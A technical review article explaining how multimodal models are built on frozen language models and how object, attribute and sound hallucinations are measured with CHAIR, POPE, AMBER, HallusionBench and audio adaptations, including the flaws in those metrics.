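# Hallucination in multimodal models built on frozen language models: how it is measured and where it comes from

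## What is a multimodal model built on a frozen language model, and what counts as hallucination in it?

A multimodal language model takes text together with an image, a sound recording or a video, and writes text. To build many of these models, developers took a language model trained only on text, attached a network that turns images or sounds into lists of numbers, and trained another part to connect the two. Often they kept the language model frozen, meaning unchanged. These models describe photographs and answer questions about them, but they also report things that are not there, such as tablecloths on bare tables.

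Researchers call these false reports hallucinations. A popular explanation is that the multimodal model inherits them from the language model, which learned from text which things tend to go together and mentions them whether or not they are in the picture. A rival explanation is that the error arises earlier, in the network that turns the picture into numbers or in the part that passes those numbers to the language model. To test either explanation, we need to know what the parts are and which of them training changes.

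### How a text model takes in a picture

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. (Strictly it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) For a text made of tokens s₁ to s_T, training raises the sum

log p(x) = Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

over a very large body of text. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Internally it never handles words as such. It looks each token up in a table that gives a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and its layers operate on those vectors. Nothing in the layers requires that a vector come from the table, and that is how a picture can get in.

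Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023), in *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*, built a model called FROMAGe that shows the procedure almost bare. CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, turns a picture into a vector v. A trained matrix W converts v into one or more vectors of the same length as the token vectors of OPT, an openly available language model with 6.7 billion parameters. That length is 4,096, and in their main setup a single such vector stands for the whole picture. It goes in front of the caption, and the captioning objective becomes

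Σₜ log p(sₜ | vᵀW, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁).

The error signal passes back through the language model to reach W without changing the model's weights. About 97% of the parameters stay fixed, and training takes a day on one graphics processor.

If the language model can already guess a word from the caption so far, that word adds little to the error, whether or not v contains any information about it. Training therefore does little to make W transmit what the text already makes obvious.

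Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, write the general form, which covers images, video and audio alike. In slightly condensed notation it is

O = LLM([C(E(X)); T]).

X is the image, sound or video. E is the **perception encoder**, such as CLIP for images or Whisper for speech, which turns X into vectors. C is the **connector**, which reshapes those vectors into ones the language model can process. T is the text, already in vector form, and the square brackets join the two sequences end to end. LLM is the **language backbone**, the pretrained text model that generates the output O. A component is **frozen** if its weights do not change during multimodal training. In the family that Shukor and Cord study, E and LLM are frozen and only C is trained.

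### Two ways of connecting the parts

The formula describes a design in which perceptual vectors sit in the input like extra words. The best-known example is *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023). With a CLIP encoder, an image first becomes 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The connector, a small transformer called the Q-Former, uses 32 learned queries to extract what is relevant to text. It returns 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, less than a tenth as many numbers as it received. A linear layer then converts these vectors to the size the backbone takes, and they go before the text. Li and colleagues call the Q-Former an information bottleneck and consider this an advantage because it keeps irrelevant detail out of the backbone. However, the backbone cannot recover anything the 32 vectors leave out. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents BLIP-2 as the template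 for joining frozen models with a trainable connector.

*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) simplifies this design further. It reuses BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former, keeps both frozen, and trains a single linear layer to feed their output to Vicuna, a version of the language model LLaMA tuned for conversation. The main training run took about ten hours on four processors.

Flamingo, the DeepMind model that Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, introduced, works differently. The image vectors do not join the text. The builders instead inserted new layers between the frozen layers of the backbone, and in these **cross-attention** layers each text position computes a weighted mixture of the image vectors and adds it to its own vector h. Leaving out some detail, the update is

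h ← h + tanh(α) · A(h, P),

where P stands for the image vectors, A for the cross-attention, and α for a learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the model at the outset behaves exactly like the text model, and the picture gains influence only as α moves away from zero. Video enters the same way: the encoder processes one frame per second, and the connector condenses the lot into 64 vectors.

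When image vectors are part of the input, the backbone's own layers process them. With cross-attention, the image reaches the text through layers that the text model never had, and there can be many of them. Li and colleagues count 10.2 billion trained parameters in the largest Flamingo and 188 million in BLIP-2. A model with a frozen backbone can therefore still have many trained parameters, and an error in Flamingo could arise in parts that did not come from an earlier model.

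Both designs remain in use. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes one backbone that takes in images and video through cross-attention and speech as input vectors. Among the newer models in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.2 uses cross-attention, while LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 use input vectors.

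### Frozen, lightly adapted and fully trained backbones

Developers freeze the language model partly to save money and partly because training it on captions can make it lose some of its existing abilities. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announcement, the company trained the image encoder and cross-attention layers of Llama 3.2 Vision but deliberately left the language model's parameters unchanged to preserve its abilities, so that developers could use the result as a drop-in replacement for the text-only Llama 3.1.

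Some methods fall between freezing the language model and training all of it. LoRA, a common one, leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and learns a small correction to each. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to Vicuna in a variant of MiniGPT-4 and added training data, accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, rose from 32.2% to 43.5%. *LLaMA-Adapter* (2023) is a borderline case because it keeps LLaMA's own weights fixed but inserts small trained attention components into the model. Its successor also makes some parameters throughout the language model trainable. According to a survey, *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), the successor trains about 14 million parameters, compared with 1.2 million in the original.

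LLaVA is at the far end of this range. Liu, Li and colleagues trained it in two stages (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The first stage trains only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, while the encoder and backbone stay frozen. The second trains the connector and the entire backbone on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images. Later that year, Liu, Li and colleagues presented LLaVA-1.5 (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), which keeps this recipe but uses a two-layer connector, higher-resolution images and more data.

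| Model | Input | Backbone | Backbone weights in multimodal training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo (2022) | images, video | Chinchilla | frozen; new layers inserted | Alayrac and colleagues |
| BLIP-2 (2023) | images | OPT or FlanT5 | frozen | Li and colleagues |
| MiniGPT-4 (2023) | images | Vicuna | frozen; lightly adapted in one variant | Zhu and colleagues |
| LLaMA-Adapter (2023) | images | LLaMA | frozen; small attention parts added | *LLaMA-Adapter* |
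| LLaVA (2023) | images | Vicuna | frozen at first, then fully trained | Liu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | images | Vicuna | frozen at first, then fully trained | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 speech interface (2024) | speech | Llama 3 | frozen | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 3 video adapter (2024) | video | Llama 3 | frozen; new layers inserted | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (2024) | images | Llama 3.1 | frozen; new layers inserted | Meta |

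LLaVA-1.5 is the usual test subject in research on hallucination, largely because it is open. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) still trains the 7-billion-parameter version because its data are public and its training is fully reproducible. But its backbone did not stay frozen, since the second stage of training updated it on 665,000 examples of image data. When an experiment finds that LLaVA-1.5 relies on expectations drawn from text, those expectations may have come from Vicuna's original text or from the captions and answers used in the second stage, and the experiment alone does not distinguish between these sources. Shukor and Cord addressed this problem by building their own variants of LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen backbone.

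### What counts as hallucination

Hallucination here means output that asserts something the image, sound or video does not support. Suppose a photograph shows a green banana beside a bowl on a kitchen counter. A model that mentions a knife makes an **object hallucination**, because it names something that is not in the input. Calling the banana yellow is an **attribute hallucination**, which gives a real object the wrong property. Saying the banana is in the bowl is a **relation hallucination**, which gets the relation between two real objects wrong. Given a video or audio recording of the same scene, a model might also report a sound, action or sequence of actions that did not occur, such as somebody peeling the banana or dropping the bowl. This is an **event hallucination**. The most common measures for images, CHAIR (which counts absent objects in captions) and POPE (which asks yes-or-no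 questions about objects), cover only object hallucination.

Hallucination is different from stating a false fact about the world. Most bananas are yellow, but calling the banana in this photograph yellow is still a hallucination because the photograph shows otherwise. A model may also recognise a famous building correctly and then give the wrong year for its construction, which it could not have learned from the photograph. Li and colleagues list "inaccurate knowledge from the LLM" among the reasons for BLIP-2's bad answers, and mistakes of that kind plainly do come from the backbone, but they are not evidence that the hallucinated knife does too.

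The literature does not always distinguish the two. Zhu and colleagues write that MiniGPT-4 inherits the tendency to hallucinate "nonexistent knowledge" from the language model it is built on. Their example is a picture in which the model reports white tablecloths that are not there, which is an error about the image rather than a gap in knowledge. The model also misplaces a window in the same picture, a relation hallucination under the definitions above. They attribute this second error to too little training data about where things are.

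Leaving something out is not hallucination, however serious the omission, so a model can hallucinate less simply by saying less. A guess that happens to be true is still a hallucination if nothing in the input supports it. Questions can invite such guesses. For example, "What colour is the chair?" contains a **false presupposition** if there is no chair, and any colour the model names will be wrong.

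### What a multimodal model could inherit

The claim that multimodal models inherit weaknesses from their language models goes back at least to Flamingo. In their discussion of limitations, Alayrac and colleagues wrote that their models build on pretrained language models and "directly inherit their weaknesses". They added that the language model's priors, though generally helpful, may play a role in occasional hallucinations and ungrounded guesses. In the appendix, they say only that they suspect this. They give three kinds of example: answers that are likely given the text but wrong given the image, similar errors provoked by an irrelevant question, and guesses made when the image does not give enough information to answer. These examples are consistent with the suspicion but do not test it, since a poor image encoder combined with a fluent language model could produce all three.

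The word "inherit" is also too broad. Koh and colleagues use it for a benefit, the world knowledge that FROMAGe gets from OPT. Applied to hallucination, it can mean at least three things.

*Inherited content*, the simplest kind, is the set of associations that pass from the text model to the multimodal one. For example, the backbone learned from text that forks go with knives, and it mentions a knife when the image shows only a fork. Researchers speak of a **language prior**, the probability the model gives a word from the text alone, and of a **co-occurrence prior**, the expectation of one object because others that often accompany it are present. A co-occurrence prior can just as well come from photographs, in which forks also lie next to knives, so the encoder or the connector may have learned it instead of the backbone.

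*Inherited machinery* is the claim that the layers and attention heads that complete a sentence in the text model also produce the wrong word in the multimodal one, whatever that word is. Shukor and Cord provide some support for the general idea. They scored the weights of frozen backbones by importance for different inputs and kept the highest-scoring ones. The weights that mattered for a set of image questions overlapped heavily with those that mattered for audio captions (0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical) and for plain text (0.65). However, the score depends partly on the size of each weight, which is the same for every input, so some overlap would appear in any case. Shared components must also produce the right words as well as the wrong ones. Shukor and Cord trace hallucination mainly to poor alignment between perceptual and textual vectors inside the model, which points at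 least partly to the connector.

A multimodal model can also have an *inherited habit* of answering when unsure. Text models learn to continue text, and a fluent continuation is usually an answer. A backbone with this habit will name a colour for the absent chair even if it doesn't associate chairs with any particular colour. The habit comes from the text model, but the specific answer can come from anywhere.

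These claims can all be true together, but they lead to different predictions. Researchers can replace the backbone, train it on image data, or run it without the image or sound. The last row of the table gives the rival account.

| If the cause is | Swap the backbone | Train the backbone | Remove the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| inherited content | the invented objects change, following the new backbone's associations | they shift towards pairings common in the new data | the text alone already favours the same wrong words |
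| inherited machinery | other components produce the error, but ones that did similar work in the new text model | after light training, switching off the same components still reduces the error | the same components drive the output |
| an inherited habit | the rate of error follows the new backbone's readiness to decline | examples with "no" or "cannot tell" as the right answer lower the rate, without better perception | the model answers questions about a picture it never received |
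| the encoder or connector | the same errors persist | little changes, unless the backbone learns to compensate | the wrong words lose their advantage |

None of these experiments is as clean as it looks in the table. A connector fits one particular backbone, so swapping the backbone normally means training a new connector, which changes two things at once. Meta's Llama 3 team came close to avoiding this. They trained the image adapter on the base language model, then swapped in the instruction-tuned weights and continued training the encoder and adapter with the language model frozen. This works when the two language models are closely related. Backbones from different families may have been trained on many of the same web pages, so a swap could leave the invented objects unchanged even if they come from the training text.

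Removing the image shows what a model learned from text alone only if its language model is frozen. Without an image, Flamingo falls back to the behaviour of its language model, as Alayrac and colleagues note, and MiniGPT-4 without its image vectors is Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5's language model was trained on image data in the second stage, so its guesses without an image no longer reflect only what it learned from text.

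Habits are the hardest to trace, because multimodal training creates new ones. The original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, which Liu and colleagues, in the LLaVA-1.5 paper, attribute to a lack of such questions in its training data. Models with frozen backbones can develop habits this way too. InstructBLIP, a descendant of BLIP-2, trains only its Q-Former on instructions, yet it became prone to short answers. When asked whether a picture was unusual and told to explain in detail, it replied "yes". Multimodal training can also give a backbone another language model's associations. A text-only version of GPT-4 generated the 158,000 examples used to train LLaVA's backbone on images, working from captions and object coordinates without the pictures.

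## How is object hallucination measured in models that read images?

Researchers measure object hallucination mainly with CHAIR, which scores descriptions, and POPE, which scores answers to yes-or-no questions. According to *From Pixels to Prompts*, no measure has become standard, and researchers tend to report both. The two can rank the same models quite differently, so a claim about the cause of hallucination may hold under only one measure.

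### CHAIR: counting absent objects in captions

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. CHAIR relies on MSCOCO, or COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Annotators wrote captions for these photographs and outlined objects of 80 types in them, such as people, forks and dining tables.

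To score a model's caption, a program splits it into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles compounds separately so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. The program then lists the objects in the picture, taking them from the object outlines and, by the same word matching, from the human captions. Any object in the model's caption that is missing from this list counts as hallucinated.

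The list of objects in an image needs to combine annotators' outlines with human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone made the hallucination rate too high. Of the tables in images, annotators outlined only dining tables, but people also write "table" for a coffee table. Human captions leave out many objects.

CHAIR has an instance form and a sentence form, and lower is better for both:

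CHAIRᵢ = mentions of absent objects / all object mentions

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

Suppose a model writes four captions with 8, 5, 4 and 3 object mentions, 20 in all. The caption with 8 mentions includes two objects that are not in its image, the one with 4 includes one, and the other two include none. Then CHAIRᵢ is 3/20, or 15%, and CHAIRₛ is 2/4, or 50%.

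Some later papers misstate the denominator of the instance form. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) prints the correct formula but describes it as a proportion of "all golden objects", meaning the annotated ones. If the four pictures contained 30 annotated objects, that reading would give 10% instead of 15%, and the figure would fall further for more crowded pictures even if the captions stayed the same. The 2018 paper also gives the correct formulas, but one sentence wrongly describes CHAIR as the proportion of words that *are* in the image.

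The captioning models of 2018 mentioned an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. To check that CHAIR captures something people care about, Rohrbach and colleagues asked workers to rate captions for 500 images. Adding CHAIR to METEOR, an older metric based on overlap with human captions, raised the correlation with these ratings from 0.27 to 0.30. The gain was small, but two other overlap metrics improved by similar amounts.

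### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, a different team from the makers of BLIP-2, replaced the caption with a series of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 COCO images and six questions per image. Three questions name objects that are present, and three name objects that are absent. The test comes in three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects. For the photograph of a banana and a bowl on a kitchen counter, they might work like this:

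- *Random* questions name any absent type, perhaps an elephant.
- *Popular* questions name the absent types that are most common in the whole collection, perhaps a person.
- *Adversarial* questions name the absent types that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture, perhaps a knife.

Each version has 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,500 with the answer "no". There are four possible outcomes:

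| | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | correct (true positive, TP) | hallucination (false positive, FP) |
| Model answers "no" | omission (false negative, FN) | correct (true negative, TN) |

The scores follow from these counts:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all questions

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

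Li and colleagues use F1 as their main score. Half of their questions ask about objects that are present, so a model that always answers "yes" has 50% accuracy and precision, 100% recall, and an F1 of 0.67. A model can therefore score 0.67 without using the picture. MultiModal-GPT, an early model, produced exactly this result on the popular and adversarial questions. The original LLaVA answered "yes" 95% to 99% of the time and scored between 0.67 and 0.69.

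### Omissions and inventions

Only a wrong "yes" is a hallucination, so a model that always answers "no" never hallucinates. If half the objects asked about are present, its accuracy is 50%, but its F1 is zero by the usual convention because it never identifies a present object. Many papers present accuracy and F1 as measures of hallucination, although both also count omissions, where the model answers "no" about an object that is present.

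Models with the same accuracy on POPE can differ greatly in how often they answer "yes" about absent objects. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, ran POPE on two versions of MiniGPT-4 with different backbones. Both had an accuracy of 54.8%, but the version with Llama 2 answered "yes" to 88% of the questions and the version with Vicuna to 20%. If every answer was a plain "yes" or "no", these figures imply that the Llama 2 version answered "yes" for about 84% of the absent objects and the Vicuna version for about 15%.

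A general tendency to answer "yes" should raise the error rate as much for absent objects chosen at random as for adversarial ones, which are chosen to fit the scene. The scores that Li and colleagues report for InstructBLIP imply that it wrongly affirmed about 16% of the random objects and 45% of the adversarial ones. A tendency to answer "yes" does not explain that gap by itself. The model was also more likely to affirm objects that fit the scene, though the scores do not show whether it learned those associations from text or from pictures.

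### AMBER, MMHal-Bench and HallusionBench

COCO's 80 object types leave out most of what a picture can contain. For *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), annotators labeled 1,004 images with 337 object types, including background such as floors and carpets. Models describe the images and answer more than 14,000 yes-or-no questions about them, which also cover attributes, numbers, actions and whether two objects touch.

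AMBER's version of CHAIR computes a rate for each description and then averages the rates. For the four captions above, this gives (2/8 + 0 + 1/4 + 0) / 4, or 12.5%, where the 2018 formula gives 15%. The answer to every existence question in AMBER is "no", so a model that always answers "no" would score perfectly on them. Wang and colleagues compute precision and recall for "no" answers, whereas POPE computes them for "yes" answers.

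Some hallucinations do not fit a yes-or-no format. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about the gender of a motorcycle's rider. The question has a false presupposition, since the motorcycle is parked and nobody is riding it. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a retrained version said a man. The team built MMHal-Bench for such cases, with 96 open questions covering eight kinds of task. They chose the questions partly because they were hard for the original LLaVA, which puts that model at a disadvantage in comparisons.

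*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models use the image at all. It has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, including charts, maps and optical illusions. Experts edited 181 of the images to change the correct answers. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly for every version of the image, so a model that answers from memory fails. GPT-4V scored 31%, and the 14 other models scored below 16%. Much of what the benchmark measures has little to do with absent objects, since misreading a chart also counts as an error. But changing the image while keeping the question fixed comes closer than CHAIR or POPE to showing whether an answer depends on the image.

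MMHal-Bench and HallusionBench use a language model to judge open-ended answers. In HallusionBench, GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer without seeing the image. Guan and colleagues noticed that its verdicts varied even at settings meant to prevent this, so they ran it three times and averaged the results. The averages agreed closely with their manual checks, probably because GPT-4 only had to recognise a "yes" or a "no".

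Grading the severity of a hallucination is harder. When Yan and colleagues had people check the answers, the scores from MMHal-Bench's judge correlated at 0.75 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.96 for POPE. In their own benchmark, HQH, the judge only checks whether the main answer matches the reference and counts any further claims that contradict the image. This raised the correlation to 0.96. However, HQH counts every mismatch as a hallucination, including omissions and miscounts.

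### The effect of length and wording

CHAIR was designed for captions of about nine words, but researchers now apply it to much longer texts. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses 500 random COCO images and allows up to 512 tokens per description. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) sets the same limit and asks the model to describe the image "in detail".

Caption length affects the sentence form most. If every object mention has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with 5 mentions has a 23% chance of containing an error and one with 20 mentions has a 64% chance. In practice the instance form also rises with length, although it would not if the error rate per mention were constant. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", the average length rose from 64 to 91 words, CHAIRᵢ from 10.5% to 18.8%, and CHAIRₛ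 from 32.7% to 62.7%. Wang and colleagues found that absent objects tend to appear in the middle and later parts of a description, so longer texts seem to be less reliable per mention.

Even a trivial change in the wording of a prompt can change the CHAIR score. Yan and colleagues prompted one version of InstructBLIP with "Describe the image" and got descriptions averaging 105 words, with a CHAIR of 15.1%. With "Provide a description of the image", the average fell to 10 words and CHAIR to 3.7%. A method that shortens descriptions will therefore appear to reduce hallucination.

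*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can get a perfect CHAIR score by naming one object correctly in the whole test and otherwise writing "A natural scene". AMBER guards against this by also reporting coverage, the share of annotated objects that a description mentions. GPT-4V covered 67% of the objects and had a CHAIR score of 4.6%, while Qwen-VL covered 49% and had a score of 5.5%. Yet 31% of GPT-4V's descriptions contained an absent object, compared with 24% of Qwen-VL's, perhaps because GPT-4V mentioned more objects in each description.

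Li and colleagues presented POPE as a more stable alternative to CHAIR. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69, while its CHAIRᵢ ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. But LLaVA answered "yes" to almost every question, which keeps F1 near 0.67 regardless of wording. Yan and colleagues used a harder test, negating the questions so that the correct answers flipped. Across 20 model versions, the correlation between the original and negated scores was only 0.36. Qwen-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 50% because it answered "no" to nearly all the negated questions. Some of the discrepancy may come from trouble with negation rather than with recognizing objects, but the results show how much a POPE score can depend on a model's tendency to favor one answer.

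### Short lists, wrong labels and familiar pictures

CHAIR cannot detect invented objects outside its list of COCO's 80 object types. Li and colleagues give an example in which models invent a beverage and a condiment, neither of which would count. Wang and colleagues found that open models tend to invent people, whereas GPT-4V tends to invent background such as sky, sun and clouds, which are also not on the list. A model can therefore score better on CHAIR simply because the objects it invents are not on the list.

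Word matching also produces false alarms. According to Kaul and colleagues, CHAIR counts the "seat" in "toilet seat" as a chair, and counts people as present when a description says how inviting a fruit stand would look to shoppers. They estimate that about 9% of the hallucinations CHAIR flags are false alarms. Their method, THRONE, asks small language models whether each description implies that a given object is present. It counts an answer only if three models agree across three wordings of the question, which reduces the false alarms to about 4%.

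POPE avoids word matching but depends on the same COCO labels. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. In one image, the object labeled "umbrella" was a kite that someone was carrying over the shoulder. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, often because annotators had missed a person in the background. A model that notices a missed object is counted as hallucinating. These problems with "no" answers were rare for random questions and more common for popular and adversarial ones, because objects that fit a scene are more likely to be in it.

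Relabelling also involves judgement. An earlier correction, in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024), treats the label "TV" on a computer monitor as an error, but Kaul and colleagues note that COCO's definition of "TV" includes monitors.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels in POPE, removed the ambiguous questions and tested 17 open models. The table gives results for six of them, averaged over the three versions of POPE. The error rates in the last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

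| Model | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 91.3% | 13.9% | 1.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% | 94.2% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 88.8% | 91.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8% | 88.2% | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 94.1% | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 2.9% | 9.9% |

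InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth when the labels were corrected. Most of its apparent omissions had been label errors or ambiguous cases, and its count of missed objects dropped from 98 to 12. Even with corrected labels, a model can have a high F1 and still hallucinate more than others. Ovis2-4B has the best F1 of all 17 models, but it answers yes for nearly twice as many absent objects as PaliGemma2-3B does.

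The models may also have been trained on the test images. Li and colleagues note that developers built most of the image instructions used in training from COCO. They also advise caution about InstructBLIP's results on A-OKVQA, another image set, because the model was trained on it. To limit this problem, Wang and colleagues took AMBER's images from the unlabelled COCO test set and a free photo site. Kaul and colleagues repeated their test on Objects365, which was not in the training data of the models they tested. Scores were much lower, partly because Objects365 has many more object types, but the models ranked in nearly the same order with one outlier excluded (a rank correlation of 0.90). Training on COCO may therefore inflate the scores without changing the ranking much.

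### Descriptions and questions can disagree

A model can hallucinate an object when asked about it but not when describing the image, or the reverse. Kaul and colleagues show LLaVA-1.5 a picture of a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a car. Its description doesn't mention a traffic light, but when asked whether there is one, it answers yes and adds that the man is standing near it. Another model answers that there are no apples in a picture of a fruit stand, then includes apples in its description.

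The rank correlation between POPE and THRONE scores was only 0.2, though this estimate is imprecise because it covers just 11 models. LLaVA-1.5 did much better than its predecessor on POPE (F1 of 86% against 73%) but worse on THRONE's main score for descriptions (67% against 77%). Both scores also depend on omissions, so the correlation does not directly compare two rates of hallucination.

Li and colleagues reported strong agreement between models' captions and their yes-or-no answers. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects that it denied when asked, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned 5 of 1,445. These results are compatible with a low rank correlation, because a model may rarely mention objects it would deny and still affirm many that it would never have mentioned. A POPE question names the object, whereas in a caption the model has to produce it. An experiment that reduces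 wrong "yes" answers may only have made the model less likely to affirm an object because the question names it.

Kaul and colleagues also argue that POPE greatly underestimates hallucination because it includes questions about so few absent objects. When they asked about all 80 object types in 5,000 images, LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 82% to 59%. Much of such a fall comes from the higher proportion of questions about absent objects. If a picture contains 4 of the 80 types, a model that answers "yes" for all four and for 5% of the 76 absent types will give about four wrong "yes" answers, so its precision will be about 51%. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, the same model would have a precision of about 95%. The share of absent objects it wrongly affirms is 5% in both cases, so that share is better than precision for comparing results between tests.

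### Scores of recent models

POPE remains in wide use. *ESC* (2026) reports it alongside HallusionBench. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses a larger version with 27,000 questions from three image sets and applies the corrected labels to the COCO part. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a set based on Pascal VOC, an older image collection, with three questions about absent objects for every question about a present one. A model that always answers "yes" would get an accuracy of 25% and an F1 of 0.4 on this set, so the scores are not comparable with POPE's.

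*SAKED* (2026) compares ways of choosing words during generation, and its best average F1 is 0.85. All 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested a year earlier scored higher on the original labels, so this score doesn't show what the best models of 2026 can do. Neuhaus and Hein's comparison covers open models up to early 2025 and none of the leading commercial ones.

The random questions no longer separate those 17 models much. On the original labels, the models said "yes" to between 0.7% and 7% of the random absent objects, and for most models, wrong labels had hidden about half of the remaining errors. The adversarial questions still separated them, with rates from 4% to 34%. F1 on the same questions ranged only from 83.5% to 88.3%, because models that invented fewer objects also tended to miss more of the objects that were present. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, a test in the same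 format with harder absent objects. For stronger models, a difference of a few points in F1 on the original POPE could come from the labels alone. The rate of wrong "yes" answers to adversarial questions with corrected labels would be more informative.

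## How is hallucination measured in models that listen to sound?

The two main image measures, CHAIR and POPE, both have counterparts for sound. Researchers count the sounds that a model describes but the recording does not contain, as CHAIR does for objects, or they ask the model yes-or-no questions about one sound at a time, as in POPE. The scores are less certain than those for images because it is harder to establish what a recording contains.

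### Why sound is harder to score

Audio labels usually apply to a whole clip. For example, an annotator notes that a ten-second clip includes a dog and traffic, but not when each occurs. Sun, Zhou and colleagues point out in *SpotSound* (2026) that most large audio models learned from such labels, so they link a sound with the full clip rather than with a moment in it.

Labels also omit some sounds. Objects in a photograph mostly occupy separate areas, but simultaneous sounds add up to a single waveform, so an annotator can easily overlook a fan humming beneath a conversation. A scoring program would then count a model's correct mention of the fan as a hallucination. Other sounds are ambiguous even to a careful listener. Nishimura, Nakada and Kondo (2024), in *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models*, give the example of a tractor and a lawnmower, which people may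 need to see to tell apart.

The names of sounds form a hierarchy, too: a bark is a dog sound, which is an animal sound. If the label is "bark" and the model writes "an animal", the scorer has to decide whether the two match. Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *From Attention to Semantics*, applied several matching rules to the same descriptions. Under a rule that allowed a described sound to be either broader or narrower than the label, 14.9% of the sounds counted as invented, compared with 36.0% under a rule that allowed a difference in only one direction.

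### Asking whether a sound is present

*Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2024) adapted POPE to AudioCaps, a collection of short recordings with human captions. The test has about 30,000 questions of the form "Is there a sound of a dog in the audio?" Half name a sound that is present, and the other half name an absent sound chosen, as in POPE, by random, popular or adversarial sampling.

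The scoring differs from POPE's in that it calculates precision and recall for "no" answers, so a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of zero instead of 0.67. Random guessing gives an F1 of 0.5.

The team also scored free descriptions with ECHO. Its two forms, ECHO-I and ECHO-S, correspond to the instance and sentence forms of CHAIR. A third figure, coverage, works as it does in AMBER.

Kuan and colleagues found that the models described recordings well but answered questions about them badly. A model might correctly describe a barking dog, then answer "yes" when asked whether a cat is meowing.

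Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, ran the questions on three open models. The scores imply the following rates of wrong "yes" answers, if every answer was a plain "yes" or "no":

| Model | Random absent sounds affirmed | Adversarial absent sounds affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-7B | 87% | 89% |
| SALMONN-13B | 76% | 82% |
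| Qwen2-Audio | 81% | 83% |

Sounds that fit the scene misled these models only slightly more often than random ones. For InstructBLIP on images, the rates were 16% for random objects and 45% for objects that fit the scene. Most of the audio models' errors therefore look like a general tendency to answer "yes" rather than associations between particular sounds. But their error rates were already above 75%, so associations could not have raised them much further.

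Kuan and Lee (2024) made their own recordings for *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?* to avoid relying on incomplete labels. They mixed known sounds into a background clip, made a second version without one of those sounds, and asked the same yes-or-no question about both. Random guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time. None of the nine audio models got both right more than about 10% of the time, and Qwen2-Audio did so 4% of the time. Qwen2-Audio almost always reported the sound, both when it was present and after it had been removed.

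The models did no better on questions about events. Most scored close to 50% when asked which of two sounds came first, or whether the infant or the woman cried. Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" to 99% of the questions about order.

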